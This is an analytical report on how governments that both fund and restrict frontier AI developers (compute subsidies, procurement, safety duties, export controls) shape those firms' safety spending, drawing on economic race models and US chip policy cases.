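# When one government both funds and restricts frontier AI: conflicting incentives and their effect on safety investment

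## How public support and restrictions reach a laboratory's safety budget

Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The companies that build them need enormous amounts of compute, the processing power that trains and runs a model. Governments in the United States, the European Union, China and South Korea now help supply it by paying for chip factories, waiving taxes on data centres, opening public supercomputers to firms and signing purchase contracts. The same governments restrict the industry with safety duties, export rules and exclusion from contracts. The AI Now Institute, a research group, treats support and restriction as one activity, AI industrial policy, which it defines as the investment, regulation and government spending by which states try to build up national strength in AI. It is much less clear how the combination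 affects safety investment, meaning the staff, computing power or money that a developer devotes to reducing harm from its models, or the delay it accepts to do so.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, received both government support and restrictions within a year. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Claude became the first frontier model approved for classified government work, under a July 2025 contract with the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) put the contract's value at $200 million. After renegotiation failed, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in letters dated 3 March 2026, the first time an American firm had received that label. By May, Anthropic could not enter new defence contracts, according to Axios' *Government doubles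 down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Commerce Department placed export controls on two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a university policy group.

A firm's incentive stack is all the public measures, supportive and restrictive, that bear on its decisions at one time. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares whole countries and argues that a country's AI policy is a portfolio of laws, budgets, procurement rules and guidance that do different jobs and cannot replace one another. The same is true of the measures that affect a single firm, but two firms under one government can face quite different stacks. Anthropic's designation, for example, did not apply to its American competitors.

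### What each instrument changes

A profit-seeking laboratory will increase its safety budget until another dollar saves less than a dollar in expected losses from accidents and lost sales. A public measure can shift that point by changing the price of compute, the price of safety work, the cost of an accident to the firm, or the chance that the firm will be allowed to sell at all. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model along these lines that excludes catastrophic risks. In the model, fines raise the cost of accidents, and safety subsidies lower the price of safety work.

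The effect of a grant depends almost entirely on its purpose. A grant for a chip factory eventually makes compute cheaper, while one for safety research makes safety work cheaper. A grant with no conditions changes none of the four quantities and only makes the firm richer, which might help the safety team if the company is short of cash but probably does little otherwise.

A tax credit gives a firm back a share of what it spends on things the tax code favours. Credits for data-centre equipment lower the price of compute. A general research credit would cover a safety researcher's salary at the same rate as a capabilities researcher's, so it would make safety work cheaper, but not relative to capabilities work.

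When the state buys an equity stake in a laboratory, it changes none of the four directly, but it supplies capital and moves some of the risk to the taxpayer. The state then earns money from the laboratory's sales and may also decide whether to allow them. This could make the regulator lenient, or the state could use a vote in the boardroom to push for caution, and the share purchase alone does not determine which.

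Subsidised compute is the most direct form of support. Beijing's municipal government gives firms that run large-scale model services 100 million RMB a year in compute subsidies, and Shenzhen has a scheme of 500 million RMB a year that covers up to half of compute costs, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). Safety work also needs chips, for test runs and safety training, so the subsidy lowers part of its cost. It lowers the cost of training a larger model just as much, and the firm chooses how to use the extra compute unless the terms of the subsidy specify the use.

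Government procurement affects a laboratory's chance of selling to one very large customer. Prabhakar and colleagues note that procurement rules can turn a voluntary risk standard into a condition of selling to the state. Procurement can also pressure suppliers to loosen safeguards. Bloomberg Government described the Anthropic designation as the escalation of a fight over AI safeguards, while Axios reported that the government's lawyer told the appeals court the main issue was trust. On either reading, a supplier's limits on the use of its model can put a contract at risk.

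A safety duty makes some safety work compulsory. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, one way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes unusually far in specifying what they must fund. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, providers must give their risk managers staff, money, information and computing power. Providers that fail in their duty risk losing permission to sell. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can demand information, demand access to a model or have it recalled. These rules do not make safety work cheaper, and could make it more expensive if every laboratory has to hire from the same small pool of specialists.

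An export control requires a government licence before a product or technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. Controls on chips raise the price of compute for laboratories abroad and reduce the chip maker's sales. Controls on models limit whom a laboratory may sell to, and sometimes lead it to cut off many customers the order does not cover. The June 2026 order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

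Liability makes an accident more expensive for the laboratory that causes it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes measures that prevent harm from measures that respond to it, and liability belongs to the second group. It affects the laboratory's current safety budget only if the laboratory believes that a victim could trace the harm to it, win in court and collect damages. The threat is weaker for harm large enough to bankrupt the laboratory, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

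### Three complaints under one word

Critics who call a government's AI policy incoherent can mean that its goals conflict, that its measures cancel each other out, or that nobody can tell what the government will do next. A government can have one of these problems without the others, so they need to be distinguished.

Critics usually charge that a government that both funds and restricts frontier AI is pursuing opposed goals. The Internet Governance Project describes one camp that wants development slowed for fear of catastrophe and another that wants it accelerated to beat China, and finds the policy implications "in direct conflict". *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, is milder. It lists harm prevention, fundamental rights, innovation, industrial policy, social effects and national security as goals that every jurisdiction it studied holds at once.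 These goals are not all compatible, so each government has to set priorities. CERRE's account seems better, because a government can have conflicting goals without needing to drop one. Transport ministries, for example, want roads to be both fast and safe. How much speed and safety conflict in AI depends on the safety-performance trade-off, which is the degree to which making a model more capable makes a given level of safety harder to reach.

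Two measures offset each other when they push the same decision in opposite directions, so checking for a conflict means identifying the decision each one affects. A tax credit for building a chip factory and a ban on exporting its chips both affect whether to build the factory, and the ban removes part of the incentive the credit creates. A compute subsidy mostly affects how large a model a laboratory trains, while a testing requirement mostly affects what it does before releasing the model, so the laboratory can respond to both. *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation* (Howlett and Rayner, 2013), a review of research on policy design, gives examples of both kinds of combination. Strict regulation combined with an appeal for voluntary compliance tends to undermine itself, while regulating bad conduct and paying for good conduct tends to work.

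Government policy has also been unpredictable. In an executive order on 2 June 2026, the government asked American developers for access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before their release to other partners, and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later it imposed the mandatory controls on Anthropic's models, and eighteen days after that it lifted them. The Internet Governance Project attributes these reversals to the government's conflicting goals. That may explain what happened, but a government can hold both goals and still announce its rules in advance.

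Unpredictability may be the most damaging of the three for safety investment. In *Going Beyond Instrument Interactions*, a study of environmental policy, Rogge and Reichardt (2015) warn that large unexpected changes undermine the credibility of a set of policies. They cite a content analysis of a German solar-industry journal from 1996 to 2012, in which stable policy and political commitment mattered most to the policies' perceived credibility, ahead of the fit between instruments and the level of support. One trade journal from one industry is weak evidence for AI, but the mechanism plausibly carries over. A safety team takes years to build, so a laboratory that expects a rule to be gone by next quarter has a reason to hire lawyers instead.

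### Why a government might sensibly do both

The standard case for funding and restricting the same industry comes from environmental economics. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) starts from two kinds of externality, which are effects of an activity on people who do not control it. A polluting factory harms its neighbours, so markets produce too much pollution. A firm that invents something creates knowledge that others can use without paying, so markets produce too little invention. A rule or a tax reduces the pollution, and a subsidy increases invention. Economists summarise this in a maxim, printed in a Grist piece on climate policy, that two market failures require two policy instruments.

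Suppose a laboratory is considering a research project that costs $60 million and is worth $100 million to society, of which the laboratory can capture $40 million. The resulting model would do $30 million of harm to outsiders, which $10 million of safety work would prevent. Without government involvement, the laboratory would not start the project, because it would lose $20 million. With a subsidy of slightly more than $20 million, it would do the research but skip the safety work, since outsiders bear the harm, and society would end up $10 million ahead. If the government required the safety work but offered no subsidy, the laboratory still would not start. With the requirement and a subsidy large enough to cover the safety work too, society would end up $30 million ahead.

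The duty has added $10 million to the laboratory's costs, so the subsidy now has to exceed $30 million. In budget terms, the government's own regulator is offsetting part of its finance ministry's subsidy. But the laboratory needed the subsidy to start the research and the duty to make it do the safety work, and increasing one would not have replaced the other.

It is unclear how far this argument applies to frontier AI. Jaffe and colleagues are mainly concerned with technology that reduces pollution. Markets undersupply it because the inventor captures only part of the value of the knowledge and because, without a pollution rule, too few customers have a reason to buy it. The AI counterpart is safety research. General support for chips and compute has to be justified by the knowledge argument alone, or by national security reasons that have little to do with market failure. The industry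 also does not seem short of funding, since Prabhakar and colleagues report $109.1 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024. Jaffe and colleagues add that each new competitor's research reduces the others' expected profits, so an industry can in theory invest too much. They think evidence from other industries shows that the uncaptured value of knowledge outweighs this effect, but a race between a few laboratories could plausibly be an exception.

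### Consistent instruments, coherent policymaking

Research on policy mixes, or how several policies act together, began with combinations of instruments and later included goals and the policymaking process (Kern, Rogge and Howlett, 2019). Researchers define its terms differently. Howlett and Rayner use "coherence" for goals that can coexist. Rogge and Reichardt use it for systematic, joined-up policymaking, and use "consistency" for the content of the policies at a given moment. Their division is more useful here. Measures are consistent in the weak sense if they do not contradict each other, and in the strong sense if they reinforce each other. Under these definitions, opposed goals are an inconsistency in strategy, and measures that cancel each other out are an inconsistency in instruments. Sudden reversals are inconsistencies over time and often indicate incoherent policymaking.

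Policies can be consistent without coherent policymaking. Ministries that never speak to each other may by luck produce a subsidy and a safety rule that fit well. That fit tends not to last because, as Howlett and Rayner explain, most policy grows by layering, in which governments add new measures without removing old ones, whose beneficiaries defend them. Rogge and Reichardt doubt that full consistency or coherence can be achieved anywhere and regard both as means to better results. Germany's shift to renewable energy, their running example, involved six federal departments.

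### Four questions for any incentive stack

A subsidy may end up benefiting someone other than its recipient. Economists use the word incidence for who ultimately gains from a subsidy or bears the cost of a restriction. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* concludes from its economic model that compute subsidies paid to an AI developer ultimately benefit consumers, though they are a poor way of helping consumers when compute and data preparation are expensive. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) considers subsidies to the businesses that use a model instead, and finds that the developer can offset part of the subsidy by changing its licence fee or how adaptable it makes the model.

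Curl and Rozenshtein map the industry from chip manufacturers through cloud providers and model developers to end users, and a rule aimed at one of these groups can impose costs on another. Accident costs can also shift between groups. In Tsoy's main model, they fall entirely on the businesses that deploy an AI model and affect the developer only through the fee those businesses will pay.

Conditional funding is public support that a firm receives or keeps only if it meets stated requirements. If those requirements concern safety, the firm has a financial reason to do the safety work, and that reason grows with the amount of support. Without such a condition, the subsidy and the cost of meeting safety duties are linked only through the firm's general budget, and the subsidy may pay for more training runs instead.

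Firms might respond to a policy by hiring safety staff or delaying a release, but they might also sue, lobby, withdraw a product or do the minimum on paper. Prabhakar and colleagues deliberately limit their analysis to what policies provide as written and do not estimate outcomes. Estimating outcomes would require identifying changes in conduct that followed a policy and asking whether the firm would have made them anyway. The evidence is limited, since laboratories publish few figures on what they spend on safety.

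## What economic models predict when compute is subsidised and safety is required

There are few figures on how subsidised compute affects safety spending, so predictions have to come partly from theory. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents the model that best fits the question. In the model, several firms race to develop a powerful AI system. Each firm buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts every firm.

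### Cheaper compute for everyone

Two equations describe what a firm gets for its compute:

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Xp is the compute a firm uses to improve performance (p), and Xs is the compute it uses to improve safety (s). B and A measure how productive the firm is at improving performance and safety, respectively. The exponents β and α measure how fast performance and safety grow with compute. At an exponent of 0.5, a firm needs four times the compute to double the result. θ measures how much safety falls as performance rises. At θ = 1.5, a firm that doubles its performance without adding safety compute keeps about a third of its original safety. θ can also be close to zero or negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, because few people would buy unsafe ones.

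In this model, a firm's safety, s, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a probability of 90%. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the firms' total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every firm suffers a loss.

Now suppose a subsidy makes compute cheaper, and a firm multiplies both inputs by c. The extra safety compute raises safety by a factor of c^α, while the extra performance divides it by c^(θβ). The net effect is c^(α−θβ), which is below 1 whenever θ is greater than α/β. This gives the paper's central result: among identical rivals, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ exceeds α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. (One sentence in the paper's introduction has the condition the wrong way round, but the formal claim and the algebra agree on this version.)

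If α = β = 0.5, the threshold is 1. With θ = 1.5, doubling both inputs multiplies safety by 2^(0.5−0.75), or about 0.84. A firm with nine-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster (a 90% chance) would then have odds of about 7.6 to one (88%). To double Xp and keep safety constant, the firm would need 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as much safety compute. With θ = 0.5, doubling both inputs multiplies safety by about 1.19, so the subsidy makes the race safer without any rule.

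A firm doesn't have to scale both inputs equally. In the model, it responds to worse odds by moving some compute towards safety, but not enough to keep the odds constant. If the odds did stay constant, the firm would have no reason to change its old mix of compute, but using that mix at a larger scale lowers safety.

Jensen and colleagues checked by computer that this result held at many combinations of parameters, but they did not prove it. Many experiments show performance growing with compute roughly as the model assumes, but there is much less evidence for its assumptions about safety, and the paper contains no estimate of θ. So the model identifies the quantity that determines whether general compute subsidies are dangerous, but not which side of the threshold frontier AI is on. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether policies that make compute more expensive for everyone in a race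 would reduce the danger or increase it.

### Helping one firm

Governments rarely lower the price of compute for every competitor, since foreign rivals don't qualify and domestic programmes often select their recipients. In Jensen and colleagues' model, lowering the price for one of two identical firms at first reduces safety, unless θ is low. As that firm's price approaches zero, the probability of a safe outcome rises towards 100%.

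If the subsidy gives a firm only a small advantage, the race stays close. The firm could still lose, so it spends much of its subsidised compute on performance, and the more capable system is harder to make safe. Its rival may neglect safety to keep up. If the advantage is very large, the race is practically over. The favoured firm gains little from further performance and can afford to invest heavily in safety.

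That favourable result depends on the prize being fixed. If a more capable system is worth more even without competitors, the favoured firm has a reason to keep improving performance, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result then no longer strictly holds. This is a serious problem for applying it to frontier AI, where customers pay for capability whether or not the seller is ahead. The subsidy would also have to be extraordinarily large to put one laboratory out of reach of all others, including foreign ones.

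With more modest support, the best recipient depends on the trade-off. In one set of simulations, one firm is twice as productive at performance as the other, and the government can halve either firm's compute price. When θ is high, subsidising nobody is safest. When it is moderately high, subsidising the stronger firm is best, because a bigger lead eases the pressure on it. When θ is low and either firm can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker firm is better, because it would otherwise fall further behind and skimp on safety.

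In the model, whether public money should go to the more cautious firm depends on why that firm is cautious. Subsidising it is better if it believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If it is cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising the *less* cautious firm is often better. The less cautious firm is more likely to cut corners under competitive pressure, which a subsidy to its rival would increase and a subsidy of its own would reduce.

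Some behavioural evidence supports this mechanism. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines how people choose between safe and unsafe development in a repeated race, and reports that falling behind makes them more likely to choose unsafe development. The participants were individuals risking their own winnings, so the experiment supports the argument's claims about psychology more than any claim about company budgets.

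### Adding a required minimum

Jensen and colleagues do not include a safety rule, but their equations can be used to work out what one would have to require. Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute, uses 80 for performance and 20 for safety, and has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. A subsidy then doubles its compute to 200 units. With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5 as before, and assuming the firm does exactly what the rule requires, the outcome depends on how the regulator defines the safety minimum.

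| What the rule fixes | Safety compute | Performance compute | Performance, compared with before | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of safety work (20 units) | 20 | 180 | 1.50 times | 83% |
| Share of compute (20%) | 40 | 160 | 1.41 times | 88% |
| Level of safety (90%) | 51 | 149 | 1.37 times | 90% |

Under a rule that holds safety constant, the firm's performance still rises by 37%, compared with 50% under the loosest rule, and the subsidy pays for all of the additional safety work. A government that both funds and restricts the firm could therefore, in principle, get more capability with no loss of safety.

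A regulator can count tests and staff but cannot observe the probability of a disaster, so real duties are more likely to require a fixed amount of safety work. In this example, such a duty protects less as compute gets cheaper. The two policies would not appear to conflict, because the firm could comply fully with the duty even as the subsidy made it less effective.

### When a weak duty lowers safety

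Most AI products involve at least two companies, one that develops a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak minimum standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the company that adapts the model.

In a simple version of the economic model, revenue equals the safety of the finished product. The two companies, a developer and a specialist, split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the developer builds the AI model to a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of about 0.19.

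Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.40, which it already exceeds. With this rule, the developer earns more by doing no safety work. Before the rule, doing none would have cut its profit from 0.19 to 0.125, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the developer gets half the revenue. Now the specialist has to supply the whole 0.40 itself, so the developer earns 0.20 without spending anything, and the specialist still makes a small profit. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. With an equal split of revenue, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety.

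For the version of their model where safety is the only attribute, Laufer and colleagues prove that there is a range of minimum safety requirements that reduce safety whenever the developer and the specialist both get a share of the revenue. In their worked example, the companies renegotiate their shares after the rule is introduced. A minimum of 0.49 then reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.49, and the developer's share rises to about 88%, which leaves the specialist with no profit.

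Minimums for both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both companies wanted to invest more, but neither could trust the other to follow through. This is a reason not to assume that safety duties always cost the industry money. However, the result depends on customers paying for safety, and the model contains no accidents, so it doesn't cover harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

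Tsoy also models a developer whose customers do further safety work, but finds no backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to the stylised costs in Laufer and colleagues' paper and its lack of a direct account of competition and bargaining. The cost assumption matters a great deal. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same increment to whatever safety it receives, whereas the companies that deploy a model in Tsoy's paper aim for a total level of safety and make up any shortfall even without a rule. A minimum below that level therefore gives the developer no new opportunity to leave safety work to them. A higher minimum raises total safety, and the developer does not cut back because its safety work saves its customers money, part of which it recovers through its fee.

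Backfiring is therefore only a possibility to check for. It seems most likely where the deploying company has no safety target of its own or cannot judge the hazard. In either case, a duty on the developer removes most of the danger.

### Paying for safety work or penalising accidents

A government can also subsidise safety work directly, or make accidents more expensive. In Tsoy's model, where safety work consists of collecting data and training on it, the deploying companies aim for a total level of safety investment

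K = (e·S·b/λ)^(1/(1+e))

Some letters have been changed to avoid a clash with the equations above. λ is the price of a unit of safety work, and b is the accident penalty, the part of accident costs that safety work can reduce. S measures how strongly a company's profit responds to its costs, and e measures how quickly accidents decline as safety work accumulates.

K depends on b and λ only through the ratio b/λ. Halving the price of safety work doubles this ratio, as does doubling the accident penalty, so either change multiplies total investment by 2^(1/(1+e)), which is about 1.41 when e = 1.

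The two policies have opposite effects on the company's profits. Suppose e = 1, S·b = 100 and λ = 1, and the company has not yet done any safety work. It then buys 10 units of safety work for 10 and loses another 10 to accidents, for a total cost of 20. If a subsidy halves λ, the company buys 14.1 units, pays 7.1 for them and loses 7.1 to accidents, so its total cost falls to 14.1. The government pays the other 7.1 for the safety work. If the government instead doubles the penalty, the company again buys 14.1 units, but it pays 14.1 for them and loses 14.1 to accidents, so its total cost rises to 28.3.

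Doing both at once doubles investment to 20 units and returns the company's total cost to exactly 20. The exact match depends on e = 1, but even at other values, combining a penalty with a subsidy for the work that avoids it can raise safety a lot without making the company much poorer.

The best recipient of the subsidy depends on which companies do safety work. If deploying companies do some, subsidising them raises the total amount of safety work. If the developer already does so much that deploying companies do none, only a subsidy to the developer helps. Tsoy finds that the developer tends to invest too little for the industry as a whole, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to customers. The developer is therefore a natural recipient, and taxes on the industry could fund part of the subsidy.

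A firm that received such a subsidy as compute could use the chips for other purposes, a problem that Jensen and colleagues call moral hazard. Funding for specific tests or outside evaluations would be easier to verify, although the firm might then cut its own planned spending.

Penalties can reduce safety investment. Tsoy shows this in an extension where the developer becomes newly liable for accidents. It happens when much of the new liability is for accidents that safety work can't prevent. The liability then mainly shrinks the business, so the developer has less to protect by investing in safety. Dividing existing liability differently between the developer and its customers changes only the fee.

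The formula is of little use for catastrophes, which Tsoy leaves out. Safety training may not reduce the risk of one along a smooth curve, and a company has no record of past cases to estimate b from.

### Rewards, penalties and how risky the race is

Whether a government should slow a race depends on how dangerous the race is. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which developers either follow safety precautions or skip them and move faster. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

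If skipping precautions makes a developer v times as fast, developers as a group do better with precautions when the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/v. Precautions spread on their own only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). The 3 appears because a reckless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a reckless one, while a careful developer wins half against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one. With v = 1.5, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between these boundaries, most developers end up skipping precautions even though all of them would be better off if everyone took them.

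In that middle range, penalties that slow down reckless developers usually work at least as well as rewards that speed up careful ones. Rewards do better only when they are expensive to give but affect the recipient even more. Below 33%, a highly effective penalty can suppress fast development that would have left the group better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards avoid this problem in their simulations. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the level of risk is unknown, and that penalties suit technologies whose risk is clearly high.

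The advice applies only partly to governments. In the model, developers reward or punish each other, which slows down whoever does it, whereas a government pays with taxes. More importantly, a disaster in the model hurts only the developer that took the risk, so a 20% chance of disaster counts as a worthwhile gamble. If the public could be hurt too, precautions would be worth taking even when the risk is much lower, and much of what counts as over-regulation in the model would be ordinary caution.

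A reward in this model also differs from most compute subsidies because only careful developers receive it, so it corresponds to conditional funding. An unconditional grant speeds up careful and reckless developers alike, and nothing in Han and colleagues' results suggests that it would make either more careful.

### Subsidies that change hands

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* describes how a subsidy for a developer's customers can raise the price they pay. The developer may at first charge a low fee so that customers gain experience with its model and stay when a rival appears. A subsidy for each unit of use increases current sales, which can make a high initial fee more profitable. With the paper's illustrative values, a subsidy of 0.5 raises the fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the customer pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8 without it.

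The developer also makes its model harder to adapt, and the total benefit to firms and consumers falls even before subtracting the cost of the subsidy. This happens only for small subsidies and within a certain range of customer learning. In another range, the same subsidy benefits both developers, the customer and consumers. The paper explicitly does not claim that developers capture all the money, and it models adoption, not safety. A subsidy meant for hospitals or small firms may therefore partly benefit a frontier laboratory without imposing any safety conditions on it.

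### Firms that come and go, and rules that change

None of these models includes the possibility that public support creates new frontier laboratories. Jensen and colleagues fix the number of firms, so a company that falls hopelessly behind keeps racing instead of leaving. Tsoy notes that a strict minimum could drive the developer out of the market but does not work out who would replace it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* includes a new competitor, but not its effect on safety. This matters because several governments want a national developer in order to add a competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. If that is right, support for newcomers could reduce safety even if every newcomer is as careful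 as the incumbents.

The models also assume that firms know the rules in advance and that the rules stay the same. In a rough calculation using Tsoy's formula with e = 1, a firm that is certain the penalty for accidents will double invests 41% more. If the firm must invest beforehand and sees an even chance that the increase will be repealed before it applies, it plans for a penalty 1.5 times the old one and invests only about 22% more. A firm that expects the subsidy to disappear discounts it in the same way.

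Catastrophic risk is the largest omission from these models. Only Jensen and colleagues' model includes a disaster that hurts every competitor, and even there the firms weigh only their own losses. They would therefore invest less in safety than is best for society, whether θ was above or below the threshold. A subsidy that increased their safety investment could still leave it far too low.

### Three predictions for the cases

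General compute subsidies should mostly increase capability. Where no rule ties safety work to the scale of a model, recipients should train larger models or release them sooner, and their safety work should grow more slowly than their compute. China's compute subsidies could be used to test this prediction. It would be wrong if safety staff, testing or release delays regularly grew at least in proportion to compute after unconditional support.

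Race models predict that when a subsidy or a restriction on a competitor gives one of several close rivals a modest advantage, the others become less careful. The firms that have fallen behind should then shorten their testing periods or weaken their safety commitments soon after the measure takes effect. If those firms keep their practices unchanged, or if the favoured firm uses its lead to slow down, the models are a poor guide to policies of this size.

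Firms can be expected to resist a measure more strongly the more it reduces their profits, even when the alternatives have the same effect on safety. Penalties and strict duties should lead to lawsuits, lobbying or withdrawn products, while payment for the same safety work should meet little opposition. Opposition to a duty that comes with money for compliance should fall in between, and a firm might even ask for such a duty if it also binds the other companies whose safety work the firm depends on.

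## United States: subsidies for making chips and controls on selling them

The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, set aside $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip factories in the United States. Two months later the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and told exporters to expect a refusal. Both measures serve the same goal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the controls as an effort to keep the American lead in advanced chips and slow China's progress towards competing ones.

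The subsidies and export controls mostly affect different companies. Factory grants go to chipmakers such as Intel, Micron, Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's chips. Nvidia and AMD only design AI chips, so they don't qualify for these grants, but they lose Chinese customers because of the controls. Intel is the clearest example of a company affected by both. In March 2024 the Commerce Department offered it up to $8.5 billion in grants, and in May it revoked Intel's licence to sell chips to the Chinese company Huawei.

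### Grants, a tax credit and a share of Intel

Chipmakers had to compete for the grants, and the Commerce Department gave them much less than they wanted. In February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that makers of the most advanced chips had asked for more than $70 billion and that the department planned to give them $28 billion. The final awards included up to $7.86 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC and $4.7 billion for Samsung.

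The CHIPS Act also created a 25% tax credit for investment in factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. In July 2025 Congress raised it to 35% for facilities that open after 2025, if construction begins by the end of 2026. On $20 billion of qualifying investment, the increase is worth $2 billion. Companies don't have to negotiate for the credit and Congress put no ceiling on the total, so it may well cost taxpayers more than the grants.

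In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in unpaid support for Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. Of that, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS grants already awarded to Intel, and the rest came from a programme for secure military chips. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also gave up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received and to share in the profits from them.

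Intel therefore received capital it could keep instead of money that depended on construction milestones. Taxpayers got shares they may be able to sell at a profit, but the Commerce Department lost some of its control over how Intel uses the money. The government also became part-owner of a company whose exports it licenses.

### Grants that limit expansion in China

A grant for a factory in Arizona can free up a company's own money for a factory in China. The CHIPS Act sets conditions, known as guardrails, to prevent this. For ten years, a company that takes a grant may not materially expand its chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Act also limits joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign organisations. If the company breaks these conditions, the Commerce Department can reclaim the whole grant. The tax credit carries a similar penalty for such expansion.

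The department's final rules, issued in September 2023, allow a recipient to expand the capacity of an advanced plant in China by no more than 5%, and of a plant making older chips by less than 10%. It may build a new plant for older chips only if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in the country where the plant is located.

South Korea's government asked the Commerce Department to raise the 5% limit to 10%, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory-chip factories in China. The department refused, but it dropped a proposed $100,000 threshold for transactions that would count as breaking the expansion limit and left the amount to each company's grant agreement.

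The guardrails are a good example of what Rogge and Reichardt call strong consistency, where measures reinforce each other. The export controls restrict the equipment that a company can send to an advanced factory in China, and the guardrails stop it from using American subsidies to undermine those controls. But the threat of repayment deters a company only if it has a lot to repay. SK Hynix's grant was for up to $458 million, which is small compared with its business in China, so the equipment controls probably do more to restrain it.

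None of these conditions concerns AI safety, which is unsurprising because the recipients don't train frontier models. But other programmes could use the same legal device. A government that gave a laboratory free compute could reserve the same right to reclaim the compute's full value if the laboratory dropped its safety testing.

### Chips designed to stay under the limits

The Commerce Department measures a chip's processing power by multiplying how many trillion operations it performs per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, for a score of roughly 15,800. Chip designers can aim just below a numerical limit, as Nvidia did twice.

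| Date | Change in American policy | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above limits on both processing power and the speed of links between chips | Sold the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
| October 2023 | No more test of link speed; new limits based on processing power and on processing power per unit of chip area | Designed the H20, which had much less processing power |
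| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments |
| July and August 2025 | Promise of H20 licences, followed by a demand for 15% of the revenue | Sold very few |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200, with 25% for the government | Had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026 |

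The H20 was designed to stay within an export limit, and it was still useful for serving customers, though poor for training. Its score is about 2,400, or 15% of the H200's, but it can read its memory at more than 80% of the H200's speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model.

Nvidia had built the H20 to comply with the rules then in force, so the $4.5 billion charge resulted largely from the government changing those rules without warning. A limit on memory speed in 2023 could have prevented most of it. AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on its own chip for China for the same reason. Three months later the government reversed its policy again.

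The revenue share raised legal problems, because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports and the law behind the export controls forbids the Commerce Department from charging to consider a licence. For the H200, the administration instead used a 25% tariff, which it could collect when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. On $10 billion of sales, the government would receive $2.5 billion. Nvidia and its Chinese customers would split this cost, depending on how far Nvidia could raise its price.

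This arrangement gives the government a financial reason to approve sales its own rules treat as a security risk. So far that incentive has been small. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, but has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Beijing's own limits on Nvidia chips have also reduced demand.

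### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese laboratory that couldn't buy advanced American chips could rent them in a data centre abroad, such as in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, said the rule brings remote access closer into line with the existing limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that BIS no longer fully controls its own policy.

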